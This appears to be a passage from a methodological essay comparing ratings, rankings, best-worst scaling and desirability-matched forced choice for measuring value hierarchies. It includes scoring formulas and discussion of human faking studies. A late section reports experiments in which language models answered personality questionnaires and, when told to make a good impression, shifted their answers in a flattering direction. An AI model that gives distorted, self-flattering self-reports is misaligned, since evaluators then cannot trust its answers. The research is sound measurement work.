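| Considerate of others | 2.21 | 3.29 |
| Good manners | 2.05 | 3.13 |
| Self-control | 2.01 | 3.22 |
| Tries hard to succeed | 1.97 | 3.05 |
| Gets along with other children | 1.96 | 2.96 |
| Good student | 1.65 | 2.88 |
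| Interested in how and why things happen | 1.64 | 3.00 |
| Neat and clean | 1.48 | 2.93 |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 0.84 | 2.71 |

The two orders correlate at 0.966, and no quality moves by more than two places. But the ratings are much closer together, and even the lowest is well above the middle of the scale. Earlier studies by Feather and by Moore also found similar average orders when people ranked and rated Rokeach's values. Each person's ranked and rated orders agreed less well, mainly because raters could give several values the same score.

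The correlations between the qualities differed much more. In the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively. Self-direction qualities, such as good judgement and curiosity, formed one factor, and conformity qualities, such as obedience and good manners, formed another. The two factors correlated at 0.68, so parents who valued self-direction more also tended to value conformity more. In the sorted data, a single factor had self-direction at one end and conformity at the other.

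The scoring partly explains both results. Some parents give high ratings in general, which raises the correlation between self-direction and conformity. In a ranking, one quality can move up only if another moves down, which lowers correlations. When all the items vary equally, the average correlation is −1/(*k* − 1), the same as for centred scores. With 13 items, that is only −0.08.

The effect is much stronger when researchers add items together. Suppose that people sort *k* items at random, and compare the total score of *a* items with the total of *b* other items. If each item has variance *v*, each pair has a covariance of −*v*/(*k* − 1). The covariance between the two totals is then −*vab*/(*k* − 1), and the variance of the first total is *va*(*k* − *a*)/(*k* − 1), with the same formula for *b*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of

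−√[*ab* / ((*k* − *a*)(*k* − *b*))]

In the ratings, five of Kohn's qualities clustered as self-direction and three as conformity. With *k* = 13, *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, random rankings produce a correlation of −0.43 between the two totals. The correlation would be −1 if the two groups made up the whole list. A negative correlation between totals from a ranking is therefore weak evidence that people experience the values as opposed.

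Krosnick and Alwin tried to find out what the ratings would show without satisficing. They used a model that separates each person's general tendency to rate high from self-direction and conformity. In this model, the correlation between the two values was −0.12 in the full sample. It was −0.43 when they removed everyone who had given the same rating to at least nine of the 13 qualities, about 42% of the sample, and −0.47 when they also removed those with eight equal ratings. The link between education and self-direction also strengthened, from 0.15 to 0.35. The published version of this work, *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988), suggests that ranking may be the better method for measuring values.

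This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who truly value self-direction and conformity equally also give them equal ratings. Removing these people leaves a sample in which a larger share of respondents prefer one value to the other, and rankings record such preferences. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that some people may differentiate more than others partly because their preferences really do differ.

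### Which format predicts better

A fairer comparison relates the answers to something outside the questionnaire. In the working version of Alwin and Krosnick's paper, parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in self-direction versus conformity when parents sorted the qualities, and 27% when they rated them. Random sorting could not produce this relationship, so the sorted answers contained information about parents' priorities.

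Studies of Rokeach's values, by contrast, have found ratings more valid than rankings. Rankin and Grube found in 1980 that rankings were slightly more stable when people answered again later, but that ratings predicted other variables somewhat better. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same people rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judge the ethics of 74 behaviours. They chose 18 pairs of related values and attitudes in advance, and also correlated honesty with judgements of 18 dishonest acts. Across these 36 relationships, ratings were more valid than rankings.

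Maio and colleagues also divided the participants into three groups by how many values they had rated differently. Ratings tended to do better than rankings among those who differentiated little or moderately. This counts against the satisficing argument, which implies that ranking should help most with these people. If they had clear preferences but were too lazy to express them in ratings, ranking should have revealed them. The results make more sense if many of the ties were real and the ranks that replaced them were partly arbitrary.

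The studies may also disagree because their tasks and outcomes differed. Kohn's parents had to pick only six of 13 qualities, while Maio's participants had to rank 42 values, a much longer task. Alwin and Krosnick predicted a contrast between two kinds of value, which suits relative scores, whereas someone's attitude to an issue may depend on how much they care about a value in absolute terms.

Moors and colleagues surveyed about 5,500 members of a Dutch panel twice, at least two months apart, on 17 aspects of a job. Some rated the aspects from 1 to 5 both times, some chose the three most important and the least important both times, and the others switched format. The researchers then grouped people with similar preferences, after allowing for each rater's general level of agreement. Both formats produced an intrinsic group, who preferred interesting and responsible work, and an extrinsic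 group, who preferred things like good pay, hours and job security.

Among people who rated first and ranked later, 71% of the intrinsic group and 71% of the extrinsic group stayed in the same group. Fewer than 1% moved from extrinsic to intrinsic, while 13% moved the other way. The shares that stayed in the intrinsic and extrinsic groups were 62% and 80% among people who rated both times, and 79% and 90% among those who ranked both times. The analyses sorted raters into four groups and rankers into three, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but people's main preferences clearly stayed largely the same when the format changed.

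The fourth group, 13% of raters, barely differentiated between the items. When they later had to rank the items, they divided between the three ranking groups in almost the same proportions as everyone else. They may have had ordinary preferences that their ratings did not show, or their forced choices may have been partly arbitrary, and we can't tell which from the proportions alone.

### Social desirability in rankings

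Ranking removes the effect of the tendency to agree, but respondents can still favour the values that make them look good. The respondent in the previous section whose desirability bias put benevolence above power in the ratings would also rank benevolence first. A much smaller bias could have produced the same ranking, because a ranking records only which value is higher, not by how much. A small desirability bias can therefore reverse the order of nearly tied values, though it cannot reverse a strong preference.

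Respondents who want to appear good parents can rate honesty highest and also rank it first, so the similar averages in the two formats do not rule out this bias.

Direct evidence is scarce. Beatty, Kahle and colleagues (1985), in *Alternative measurement approaches to consumer values*, compared the Rokeach Value Survey with the List of Values, a shorter measure used in consumer research, and found some social desirability in both. Using Rokeach's survey therefore does not rule it out.

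In the extrinsic group of the Dutch job study, good pay was the top item when people ranked but only fifth when they rated, behind pleasant colleagues, equal treatment, job security and good hours. Moors and colleagues suggest that people find it acceptable to put pay among their top three, since everyone works for a living, but hesitate to rate it above other aspects of a job. But ranking pay first shows a preference for money just as openly, so it is not obvious why it should feel more acceptable. The difference might also arise because people ranked only their top three items but rated all 17. Moors and colleagues had no measure of social desirability to test their explanation.

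## Best-worst scaling: design, scoring and limits

Ranking gets harder as the list of values grows, and comparing every pair of 21 values would take 210 questions. Best-worst scaling reduces the work by showing a few values at a time and asking only which is most important and which is least important. Jordan Louviere, a marketing researcher, invented the method in 1988, and researchers now also use it in health, psychology and agricultural economics. Its main assumption is that people choose the extremes of a set more reliably than they order the items in the middle, as *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013) explains.

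*Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Best-Worst Refined Values scale (BWVr). The scale covers Schwartz's nineteen refined values and a new value, animal welfare.

### Balanced sets

The BWVr consists of 21 sets of five items. Lake and colleagues report that each item appears in five sets and that each pair of items appears together in exactly one. The sets have 21 × 5 = 105 places, enough room for 21 items appearing five times each, which is one more than the twenty values they scored.

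Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. It is incomplete because no set contains every item, and balanced because all items appear equally often and all pairs meet equally often. To see why the numbers work, take any one item. It appears in five sets, each with four other items, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 places beside it. There are also 20 other items, so each can fill one of those places:

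5 × 4 ÷ 20 = 1

If this calculation does not give a whole number, no balanced design of that size exists.

One way to build such sets is to number the items from 0 to 20 and start with 0, 1, 4, 14 and 16. Adding 1 to each number gives the second set, 1, 2, 5, 15 and 17. Repeating this step, with 0 following 20, produces all 21 sets. The method works because the gaps between the five starting numbers, measured in both directions around a circle of the 21 numbers, include every number from 1 to 20 exactly once. Each item also appears once in each of the five list positions, so no value benefits from always being at the top. The BWVr uses a design with this property, called a Youden design.

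If the design is not balanced, a value that often appears beside unpopular values would be more likely to be chosen as best than one that often appears beside popular values. Louviere and colleagues add that respondents may think a survey is "really about" any item that appears more often than the rest.

In a set of five, the item chosen as most important ranks above the other four, and the item chosen as least important ranks below the other four. Both counts include the pair formed by the two chosen items, so the two choices settle 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the ten pairs. Only the three pairs among the middle items remain unsettled. Over the whole questionnaire, 42 choices settle 147 of the 210 pairs. Smaller sets leave fewer pairs unsettled, and in a set of four the two choices settle five of the six. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), a study of how people judge the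 emotional tone of words, gives this as a reason for using sets of four.

### From choices to scores

The simplest score for an item is

(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) ÷ times shown

The score runs from −1, for an item always chosen as least important, to +1, for one always chosen as most important. In *The effect of similarity between owner's values and their perceptions*, Sneddon, Ye and Lee (2022) scored the BWVr this way for a sample of Australian pet owners.

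Suppose a respondent has a strict order of 21 values, with caring (a benevolence item) third and dominance (a power item) twentieth. The table shows the nine sets from the design above that contain caring or dominance, with items numbered in the respondent's order.

| Places of the five values in the respondent's order | Caring (3rd) | Dominance (20th) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 8, 9, 12 | Not chosen | – |
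| 2, 3, 6, 16, 18 | Not chosen | – |
| 3, 4, 7, 17, 19 | Most important | – |
| 3, 5, 10, 11, 14 | Most important | – |
| 3, 13, 15, 20, 21 | Most important | Not chosen |
| 4, 5, 8, 18, 20 | – | Least important |
| 1, 6, 7, 10, 20 | – | Least important |
| 9, 11, 16, 17, 20 | – | Least important |
| 2, 12, 14, 19, 20 | – | Least important |
| **Score** | (3 − 0) ÷ 5 = **0.6** | (0 − 4) ÷ 5 = **−0.8** |

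Caring and dominance meet only once. Nearly all the information about their relative importance comes from their comparisons with other values.

The same respondent's scores for all 21 values are as follows.

| Place in the order | Score for each value |
|---|---|
| 1st; 2nd; 3rd | 1.0; 0.8; 0.6 |
| 4th and 5th | 0.4 |
| 6th to 10th | 0.2 |
| 11th | 0 |
| 12th to 16th | −0.2 |
| 17th and 18th | −0.4 |
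| 19th; 20th; 21st | −0.6; −0.8; −1.0 |

Every respondent's scores add up to zero because each of the 21 sets adds one "most important" choice and one "least important" choice, which cancel out. The scores are therefore ipsative, like ranks and centred ratings.

The method separates values well at the ends of the order and poorly in the middle, where five values tie at 0.2 although the respondent has a clear preference among them. The grouping of items can also reverse the order of values ranked close together. For example, if the fifth-ranked value shares one set with the first and second, and another with the third and fourth, it comes first in its three remaining sets and scores 0.6. If the fourth-ranked value appears with the top three in three different sets, it comes first in only two and scores 0.4. The grouping cannot affect the score of a value that is always first or always last.

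Lake and colleagues instead used the square root of the ratio of "most" to "least" choices, which gave scores from 0.25 to 4.00. The count score is the same for a value chosen twice as most important and never as least important as for one chosen three times as most and once as least. The ratio distinguishes the two and allows 20 possible scores, compared with 11 for the count. A seminar for the Australian and New Zealand Academy of Management (ANZAM), *Using Best-Worst Scaling to measure all sorts of things* (2021), reports that the two kinds of score correlate highly.

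### The choice model behind the counts

Counting needs no theory of how people choose, but a model can show what the counts estimate. Each item has a utility *u*, its position on an unseen scale of importance. Whenever a respondent considers the item, a random error is added to its utility, so the same person may choose differently when the same set appears again. With errors of a particular distribution, the probability of choosing an item as most important follows the logit formula that Moors and colleagues used for rankings. For the least important item *l*, the signs change:

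exp(−*u*ₗ) / sum of exp(−*u*) over the items in the set

The two choices must differ, so the formulas need combining. A respondent might choose the most important item first and then apply the formula for the least important one to the remaining four. Another possibility is that they consider every possible pair of answers and choose the one with the largest difference in importance. This is the maxdiff model, in which the probability of choosing *m* as most and *l* as least important is

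exp(*u*ₘ − *u*ₗ) / sum of exp(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) over all ordered pairs of different items

Suppose a benevolence item has a utility of 1, a power item has −1, and the other three items have 0. A respondent choosing at random would name benevolence as most important and power as least important 5% of the time, because there are 20 possible answers. The maxdiff model predicts 23% for this answer and 0.4% for the opposite one.

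The formula also explains why simple counts work so well. The probability of all a respondent's answers is the product of the probabilities for each set, so the exponents in the numerators add up. In that sum, each item's utility is multiplied by the number of times the respondent chose the item as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important. The denominators depend on which items the sets contain, but not on the answers. If the model is right, the differences in counts therefore contain all the information in the data about the utilities.

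Louviere and colleagues compared count scores with model estimates in a survey of 420 Sydney residents, who chose between six weekend destinations in ten sets of three. The average count scores explained 99% of the variation in estimates from a model of the full ranking in each set, and 90% of the variation in estimates from a logit model of the "best" choices. They also explained 86% of the variation in how often people reported visiting the six places.

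A model can still correct accidents like the one with the fourth and fifth values, because it accounts for which values appeared together in each set. It also gives standard errors and can identify groups of people with different priorities. But it cannot give finite utilities for a single respondent whose choices are perfectly consistent, because no finite difference in utility makes a choice certain. How people choose the best and worst items is also unknown, and each possible process implies a slightly different model.

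### The ten-value version

An earlier questionnaire covers Schwartz's ten basic values. Each option is a group of three items from the SVS, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" for benevolence and "social power, authority, wealth" for power. Lee and colleagues chose items that had appeared in the correct part of Schwartz's circle in most of 185 earlier studies, from 81% for social order to 100% for social power.

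The ten values are arranged in 11 sets of five or six. Each value appears six times, and each pair meets three times. A design like this can be made by removing one item from an 11-item design, such as the one Tobita, Diagne and colleagues (2025) used in *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* after dividing benevolence into two items, one about people nearby and one about society. All 11 of their sets have six items, and each pair meets 6 × 5 ÷ 10 = 3 times. Each item appears in six sets, so removing one leaves six sets of five and five sets of six.

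Lee and colleagues randomly assigned members of a Western Australian consumer panel to this questionnaire (404 people) or to the SVS (202 people). Benevolence came first and power last in both groups. The researchers also mapped the correlations between the values and compared the order around the map with the circular order in Schwartz's theory. The two orders correlated at 0.99 for the best-worst scores and 0.73 for the SVS ratings. The ratings put achievement and security on the wrong side of the circle, near benevolence.

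This comparison somewhat favours best-worst scaling, which had a sample twice as large. The ratings were not centred, because Schwartz recommends raw scores for such maps, but centring might have removed part of the difference.

Adjusting the ratings greatly reduced the number of mismatched links with behaviour. Lee and colleagues found 28 significant correlations between a value and another value's behaviour with best-worst scores, 20 with adjusted ratings and 86 with raw ratings. Some of these mismatches are reasonable because neighbouring values share motives. Excluding those left 8 for best-worst scaling, 7 for adjusted ratings and 55 for raw ratings. Best-worst scaling therefore did about as well as adjusted ratings. Its slightly higher counts should not count against it, because its larger sample made weak correlations more likely to reach significance.

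The published validation by Lee, Soutar and Louviere, *The best-worst scaling approach* (2008), found the expected circular arrangement of values in a series of samples. It also supported predicted links between values and both ethnocentrism and environment-related tourist activities. *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, by Lee, Soutar and colleagues, compared best-worst scores with ratings in four countries. It found more significant correlations between values and the benefits people seek from holidays when values were measured with best-worst scores.

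The survey with best-worst scaling also took 12 minutes less on average than the otherwise identical survey with the SVS.

More recently, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, tested whether people give the same answers twice. They asked 100 people to complete the ten-value best-worst questionnaire twice in one session, and 101 others to rank the ten values twice. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. Average tau was 0.69 for best-worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking. Some participants saw different labels for the values the second time. Among those who saw the same labels, the averages were 0.82 and 0.55.

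Rankings changed most in the middle. The value in sixth place moved in 81% of cases, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. Best-worst scaling allows ties among values in the middle, unlike ranking. It also collects more answers, which normally makes a measure more reliable. However, it took 8.6 minutes, compared with 4.6 for ranking, and the experiment does not show which format is more reliable for the same amount of effort.

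### Validity and reliability of the BWVr

Lee, Sneddon and colleagues tested the BWVr in three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants. All three supported Schwartz's circle of refined values and animal welfare as a separate value. In the third study, they compared BWVr scores with the PVQ-RR and with reports of behaviour that expresses each value. Scores for the same value converged across the two questionnaires, and different values remained distinct. Answers in that study were also reliable when people retook the BWVr.

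Sneddon and colleagues found much the same circle among 1,122 dog and cat owners. The ten basic values fell within the four broad regions expected, with minor changes of order inside them. But the circle does not determine the hierarchy, so finding it again does not show that benevolence's high average is free of bias.

Lake and colleagues checked whether individual respondents chose consistently. Of the 2,875 Australian adults in their sample, 92% chose at least one item as most important in at least four of the five sets that included it. Someone choosing at random would do so about 13% of the time. This is good evidence that most people had a clear favourite, but little evidence of how carefully they ordered the other items.

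When the same people answered again two years later, their scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.51 for caring, 0.53 for dependability, 0.57 for power over resources and 0.46 for dominance. The average over all twenty values was 0.55, compared with 0.75 for fifteen personality traits that the researchers measured with rating scales. Each trait had four items and each value only one, so the longer trait measures may explain some of the difference.

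For most values, stability was higher among people who considered the value important. For power over resources, estimated stability was 0.92 near the 80th percentile of importance but 0.25 near the 20th. Lake and colleagues doubt that measurement error explains this pattern, because best-worst scaling should be least precise in the middle of the scale, but stability usually rose steadily from bottom to top.

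### Limits of the scores

When each value has only one item, the wording of that item matters. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, benevolence came out as more important when it was described as "helpful, honest, forgiving" than when it was named, while security came out as less important when it was described as "clean, national security, social order" than when it was named. Both differences appeared in ranking and in best-worst scaling. The PVQ-RR averages three items for each value, so one unusually attractive item affects the result less.

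Like centred scores, best-worst scores have no absolute level. Louviere and colleagues point out that people could choose the best and worst national leader from Hitler, Mussolini and Stalin without considering any of them good. Best-worst choices don't show whether any of the items in a set are important at all, but researchers can add a separate question about this.

Respondents who value two items equally, and above the rest of a set, must still pick one as best. Caring and dependability share a set in the BWVr, so even someone who places benevolence above everything else cannot give both a score of 1, and the two can average at most 0.9. The two power items also share a set, so their average cannot fall below −0.9.

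Repeated choices let people express some ties. In the ten-value retest, respondents had about seven different scores for their ten values. But a score of zero is ambiguous. The respondent may never have chosen the value, which may reflect indifference, or may have chosen it equally often as most and least important, which may reflect uncertainty. Louviere and colleagues advise caution when using these scores to draw conclusions about individuals, although averages over many people perform well.

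### The biases that remain

Like ranking, best-worst scaling removes acquiescence, because respondents aren't asked to agree with anything. It also removes differences in how people use a numerical scale. Translation is easier because the response labels need equivalents only for "most important" and "least important", rather than for the SVS's several degrees of importance.

The ANZAM seminar illustrates the effect with managers' views of ten marketing strategies. All 45 correlations between the ratings were positive, from 0.14 to 0.75, while the correlations between the best-worst scores ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. The ANZAM seminar presents this contrast as evidence that best-worst scaling controls acquiescence. The low correlations are weak evidence for this, because ten ipsative scores with equal variances must correlate at −0.11 on average. The task itself gives a better reason to think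 that acquiescence has gone, because respondents choose the best and worst items in each set and so cannot agree with every item.

Social desirability bias remains in best-worst scaling, as it does in ranking. A respondent whose bias puts benevolence above power in ratings would tend to favour benevolence in a best-worst set too. Because the scores count how often an item is chosen as best or worst, not how strongly the respondent prefers it, a modest bias that affects every choice can produce a large gap in scores.

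Benevolence may be especially open to this bias. Its two items were among the few in Lake and colleagues' study whose stability did not rise with importance. The researchers suggest that social norms encourage people to act benevolently however much they value benevolence. Such norms could also influence which item people choose as most important, but the researchers did not test this.

A balanced design cannot offer only equally desirable statements together, because it shows every item alongside every other. A flattering statement about caring for friends must therefore appear at some point beside an unflattering one about controlling people. A researcher who wants to match statements for desirability has to give up this balance.

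## Forced choice between equally desirable statements

Desirability matching gives up the balance of a best-worst design, because the researcher groups only statements that people judge about equally desirable. A respondent who wants to look good then gains little by choosing one statement over another. In the earlier model of a rating, matching tries to make the difference in desirability zero without changing the respondent's desirability bias.

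### Building matched pairs

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a matched questionnaire for the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience). They started with 100 published statements and dropped two about voting. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated how desirable each statement is for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated the whole list 30 times in shuffled order, and a statement's desirability is the average of its 60 ratings. As a check, the models also rated 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95, but this check covered only single words, not the statements.

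A program then selected 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair had to describe different traits, no statement could appear twice, and each combination of traits had to appear three times. Within these rules, the program first minimized the largest desirability gap in any pair and then reduced the other gaps. The final gaps were at most 0.18 points and averaged 0.03. Three pairs show the range.

| First statement | Desirability | Second statement | Desirability |
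|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Am easy to satisfy (agreeableness) | 6.63 | Talk to a lot of different people at parties (extraversion) | 6.65 |
| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

Matching uses average judgements of desirability, so two statements can be equally desirable to most people but not to a particular respondent. Matching can also fail when the situation changes. Calmness and respect may be equally admirable in general, but an applicant for an air traffic control job can guess that the employer values calmness more. Okada and colleagues advise collecting new desirability ratings for each language, culture or subject.

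### Thurstonian scoring

The simplest way to score the choices is to count how often a respondent picks the statements for each trait or value. These counts are ipsative, so they can't properly be used to compare respondents.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2013), in *How IRT can solve problems of ipsative data in forced-choice questionnaires*, address this problem with a statistical model based on work that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Like the choice model for best-worst scaling, it gives each option a utility. In the Thurstonian model that Okada and colleagues used, a statement's utility is

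utility = *a* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the respondent's score on the trait, and *a* is how strongly the statement depends on that trait. For a statement that describes the opposite of a trait, *a* is negative. The model then takes the difference between the two utilities in a pair:

*d* = (utility of right statement − utility of left statement) / √2

With a simple choice between two statements, the probability of choosing the right one is

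1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* − *κ*)))

Each pair of statements has its own threshold *κ*, the difference in utility at which the respondent is equally likely to choose either statement. Okada and colleagues had respondents rate on a seven-point scale how much better one statement fits than the other, so each of their pairs has six thresholds in ascending order.

These thresholds matter for value hierarchies. Suppose that each statement also has an average appeal *m*, which is the same for all respondents and covers both the average importance of its value and the attraction of its wording. The right statement's advantage in average appeal, divided by √2, then adds the same constant to every respondent's *d*. The formula above has no separate term for this constant, so the estimated threshold changes by the same amount in the opposite direction:

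*κ* = −(*m* of right statement − *m* of left statement) / √2

The respondents' *θ* scores do not change. Their average is set close to zero for every trait, which gives the scale a starting point, and each score measures how far a respondent is above or below the others.

In a pair with a benevolence statement on the left and a power statement on the right, and *a* equal to √2 for both, the probability of choosing power depends on *θ* for power minus *θ* for benevolence minus *κ*. If a respondent who is average on both values chooses power 10% of the time, the threshold *κ* is 2.2. In another population, the same kind of respondent might choose power 90% of the time, with a threshold of −2.2. Both populations would have average scores of zero for benevolence and power, although their hierarchies are opposite.

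The scores can mislead about individuals in the same way. Under the model, a respondent in the first population who scores +1 on power and −1 on benevolence has a 45% chance of choosing the power statement, so they still lean slightly towards benevolence. Their scores mean that they care more about power, and less about benevolence, than other people do, not that they put power well ahead of benevolence.

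Thurstonian scores are therefore normative and suit comparisons between respondents, but they do not show whether benevolence outranks power. Researchers have to judge that from how often respondents choose each value, or from the thresholds. Both also reflect any difference in desirability between the statements, so matching the statements on desirability matters even when the scoring is sophisticated.

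Recovering a respondent's overall level from choices is also difficult. If all the *a* values are positive and equal, adding one point to all of someone's trait scores doesn't change the differences between statements, so it doesn't change the choices. It helps to pair a statement that describes one trait with a statement that describes the opposite of another trait, because the difference between them depends on the sum of the two trait scores. But one statement in such a pair usually sounds much better than the other, which conflicts with the aim of pairing equally desirable statements.

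### How well people can fake matched questionnaires

Most of the human evidence comes from personality tests on which people have a reason to look good, such as tests for job applicants. Researchers compare scores from honest or low-stakes conditions with scores from people who are applying for a job or pretending to. They express the increase in standard deviations, so an increase of 1 would move an average respondent to about the 84th percentile of the honest distribution.

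*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) combined studies of forced-choice personality questionnaires and found that faking raised scores by an average of only 0.06. Questionnaires resisted faking better when their statements were balanced in desirability and when researchers scored them normatively. Scores for traits highly relevant to the job still rose more than scores for other traits. Formats in which people pick one statement from a group also resisted faking, but Cao and Drasgow wanted more studies of real applicants before judging formats that ask for the most and least fitting statements.

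Studies of forced choice and studies of ratings may differ in their participants, traits and incentives, so a low figure for forced choice does not by itself show how much the format helped. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) included only studies with matched versions of both formats.

| Increase from honest to faked answers, in standard deviations | Forced choice | Ratings |
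|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Traits desirable in the particular context | 0.61 | 0.99 |

Forced choice therefore removed a little under half of the overall increase, and a somewhat smaller share for the traits people had most reason to exaggerate. Scores from the two formats correlated at 0.73 when people answered both honestly, and at 0.59 when they faked the forced-choice version. The formats predicted outside criteria about equally well overall, but forced choice did better when people were faking.

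These are good reasons for an employer to use forced choice, but they apply less directly to a value survey, where an anonymous respondent has little to gain from a flattering profile. The experiments measured how far people can distort their answers when they try, not how far they do so in an ordinary survey.

### Matched personality questionnaires for language models

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave both formats to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models first rated the desirability of 120 personality statements from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues then put the statements in groups of three that described different traits and differed by no more than two points in desirability. They built five questionnaires with different groupings and showed each group in all six possible orders, since a model's answer can depend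 on an option's position. The models ranked the statements in each group by how well they described the model's "nature as an AI". The statement ranked first scored 1, the second 0 and the third −1, with the signs reversed for statements that described the opposite of a trait.

The models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion in both formats. Their scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost equal in the ratings, but most models scored clearly higher on conscientiousness than on agreeableness in the rankings. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the rankings.

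Li and colleagues suggest that social desirability had inflated the models' ratings for extraversion. A simpler explanation may be that many extraversion statements describe parties and friendships, which hardly apply to an AI. A model can give such a statement a middling rating, but in a ranking it has to put something last, and it may choose one of these. The experiment did not vary the pressure to give socially desirable answers, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

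Its consistency figures are also weaker evidence of better reliability than they seem. They ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 for forced choice and from 0.33 to 0.85 for ratings, but the two indices measure different things. The forced-choice index measures how often a model prefers the same statement when the order changes. With six orders, one of the two statements must win at least three times, so the index cannot fall below 0.5. The rating index compares a model's answers to statements describing a trait with its answers to statements describing the opposite, and it can fall much lower.

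Okada and colleagues varied the pressure to look good. They tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented personas, whose Big Five profiles the researchers had fixed in advance and described to the model in adjectives. For every persona, the model answered the same 60 statements as separate ratings and as 30 matched pairs, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression. The researchers fitted a single Thurstonian model to all the forced-choice answers. If they had fitted a separate model for each instruction, the thresholds could have absorbed a shift shared by all the personas.

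Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons between honest and flattering answers. With ratings, all 45 showed a statistically significant shift in the desirable direction. With matched pairs, only 4 shifts were significant, though some models still shifted noticeably.

This is a large effect, but the experiment does not show that matching caused it, because there was no forced-choice questionnaire with unmatched pairs for comparison. The reduction may come partly from having to choose at all. The questionnaire also has almost no way to detect a persona that fakes an equal improvement on all five traits. Neuroticism is the only trait whose low end is desirable, and it appears in all 12 pairs that combine a statement for one trait with a statement against another. If we count emotional stability instead of neuroticism, every pair contains either two favourable statements or two unfavourable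 ones. An equal improvement on all traits would make both statements in a pair more attractive, or both less attractive, by about the same amount, so the persona's choices would hardly change. The same would be true if the improvement were real.

The matched pairs also tended to recover the personas' intended profiles less well than ratings did. Okada and colleagues measured recovery as the correlation between the profiles they had assigned and the profiles they estimated from honest answers. Most of the forced-choice correlations still reached 0.50, which they treat as acceptable. Ratings had an advantage here because they supplied 60 answers per questionnaire, compared with 30 for the pairs. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings for recovering a persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when a model may give answers that make it look good.

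Both experiments measured personality traits, not values, so they don't show where benevolence and power would rank. They do show that matched questionnaires are practical for language models and can limit deliberate self-presentation.

### Why values are harder to match

Statements about a personality trait can be desirable or undesirable. In Okada and colleagues' questionnaire, the agreeableness statements range in desirability from "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) to "Respect others" (9.00), so the program could match them with other statements at almost any level. Statements about values have a narrower range, because values are desirable goals by definition and Schwartz's questionnaires have no reversed items. Most natural statements about benevolence describe helping, loyalty or honesty, which sound more admirable than the wealth or control over others described in many natural statements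 about power. Matching the two therefore requires an unusually attractive power statement, an unusually dull benevolence statement, or both.

For example, the respondent from the section on centring values power slightly more than benevolence, at 4.2 against 3.8. Suppose her desirability bias adds 0.2 points to a statement for each point its desirability is above 5, and subtracts 0.2 for each point below. The statements and their desirability ratings are invented.

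| Pair | Statement | Importance to her | Desirability | Effect of bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | Helping the people around her | 3.8 | 9 | +0.8 | 4.6 |
| Unmatched | Having people do what she says | 4.2 | 2 | −0.6 | 3.6 |
| Matched | Remembering her friends' birthdays | 3.8 | 6 | +0.2 | 4.0 |
| Matched | Having a say in important decisions | 4.2 | 6 | +0.2 | 4.4 |

She chooses benevolence from the unmatched pair, which contradicts her real priorities, and power from the matched pair, which reflects them. But the matched pair's success depends on the assumption in the third column that birthdays matter to her as much as helping people does, and that a say in decisions matters as much as obedience.

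Someone else might rate benevolence at 5.0 and power at 3.5 overall, but rate birthdays at only 3.2 and having a say at 4.1. This person would choose the power statement from the matched pair even without desirability bias, although benevolence matters much more to them. Matching the statements on desirability would then have replaced an error due to desirability with one due to content.

The rewritten statements may measure other values. Schwartz lists "influential" under achievement, not power, so a statement about having a say could partly measure achievement. He lists politeness under conformity, and some people remember birthdays mainly to be polite. A pair meant to compare power with benevolence could end up comparing achievement with conformity. If power were made more attractive by giving it a good purpose, such as gaining influence to reduce poverty, the statement would also involve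 universalism.

Researchers can check whether a rewritten statement still correlates with a longer scale that measures the same value. A high correlation would show that people who care more about the value also favour the statement more. It would not show that people favour the statement by the right amount on average, and the hierarchy depends on averages.

Test designers could instead pair equally unattractive statements, such as a wish to give orders and a lack of interest in friends' problems. Choosing the second would show that the respondent admits to neglecting friends more readily than to wanting control. That is some evidence about benevolence, but it doesn't directly measure which goals the respondent considers important, which is what a value hierarchy describes.

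### Bias or part of valuing

This loss of content is easier to justify if desirability distorts the answers than if it partly reflects how important a value is, as Schwartz and Bardi's account of benevolence implies. He et al. describe a similar disagreement about desirable responding in general, which some researchers treat as a nuisance and others as a real difference between individuals and cultures.

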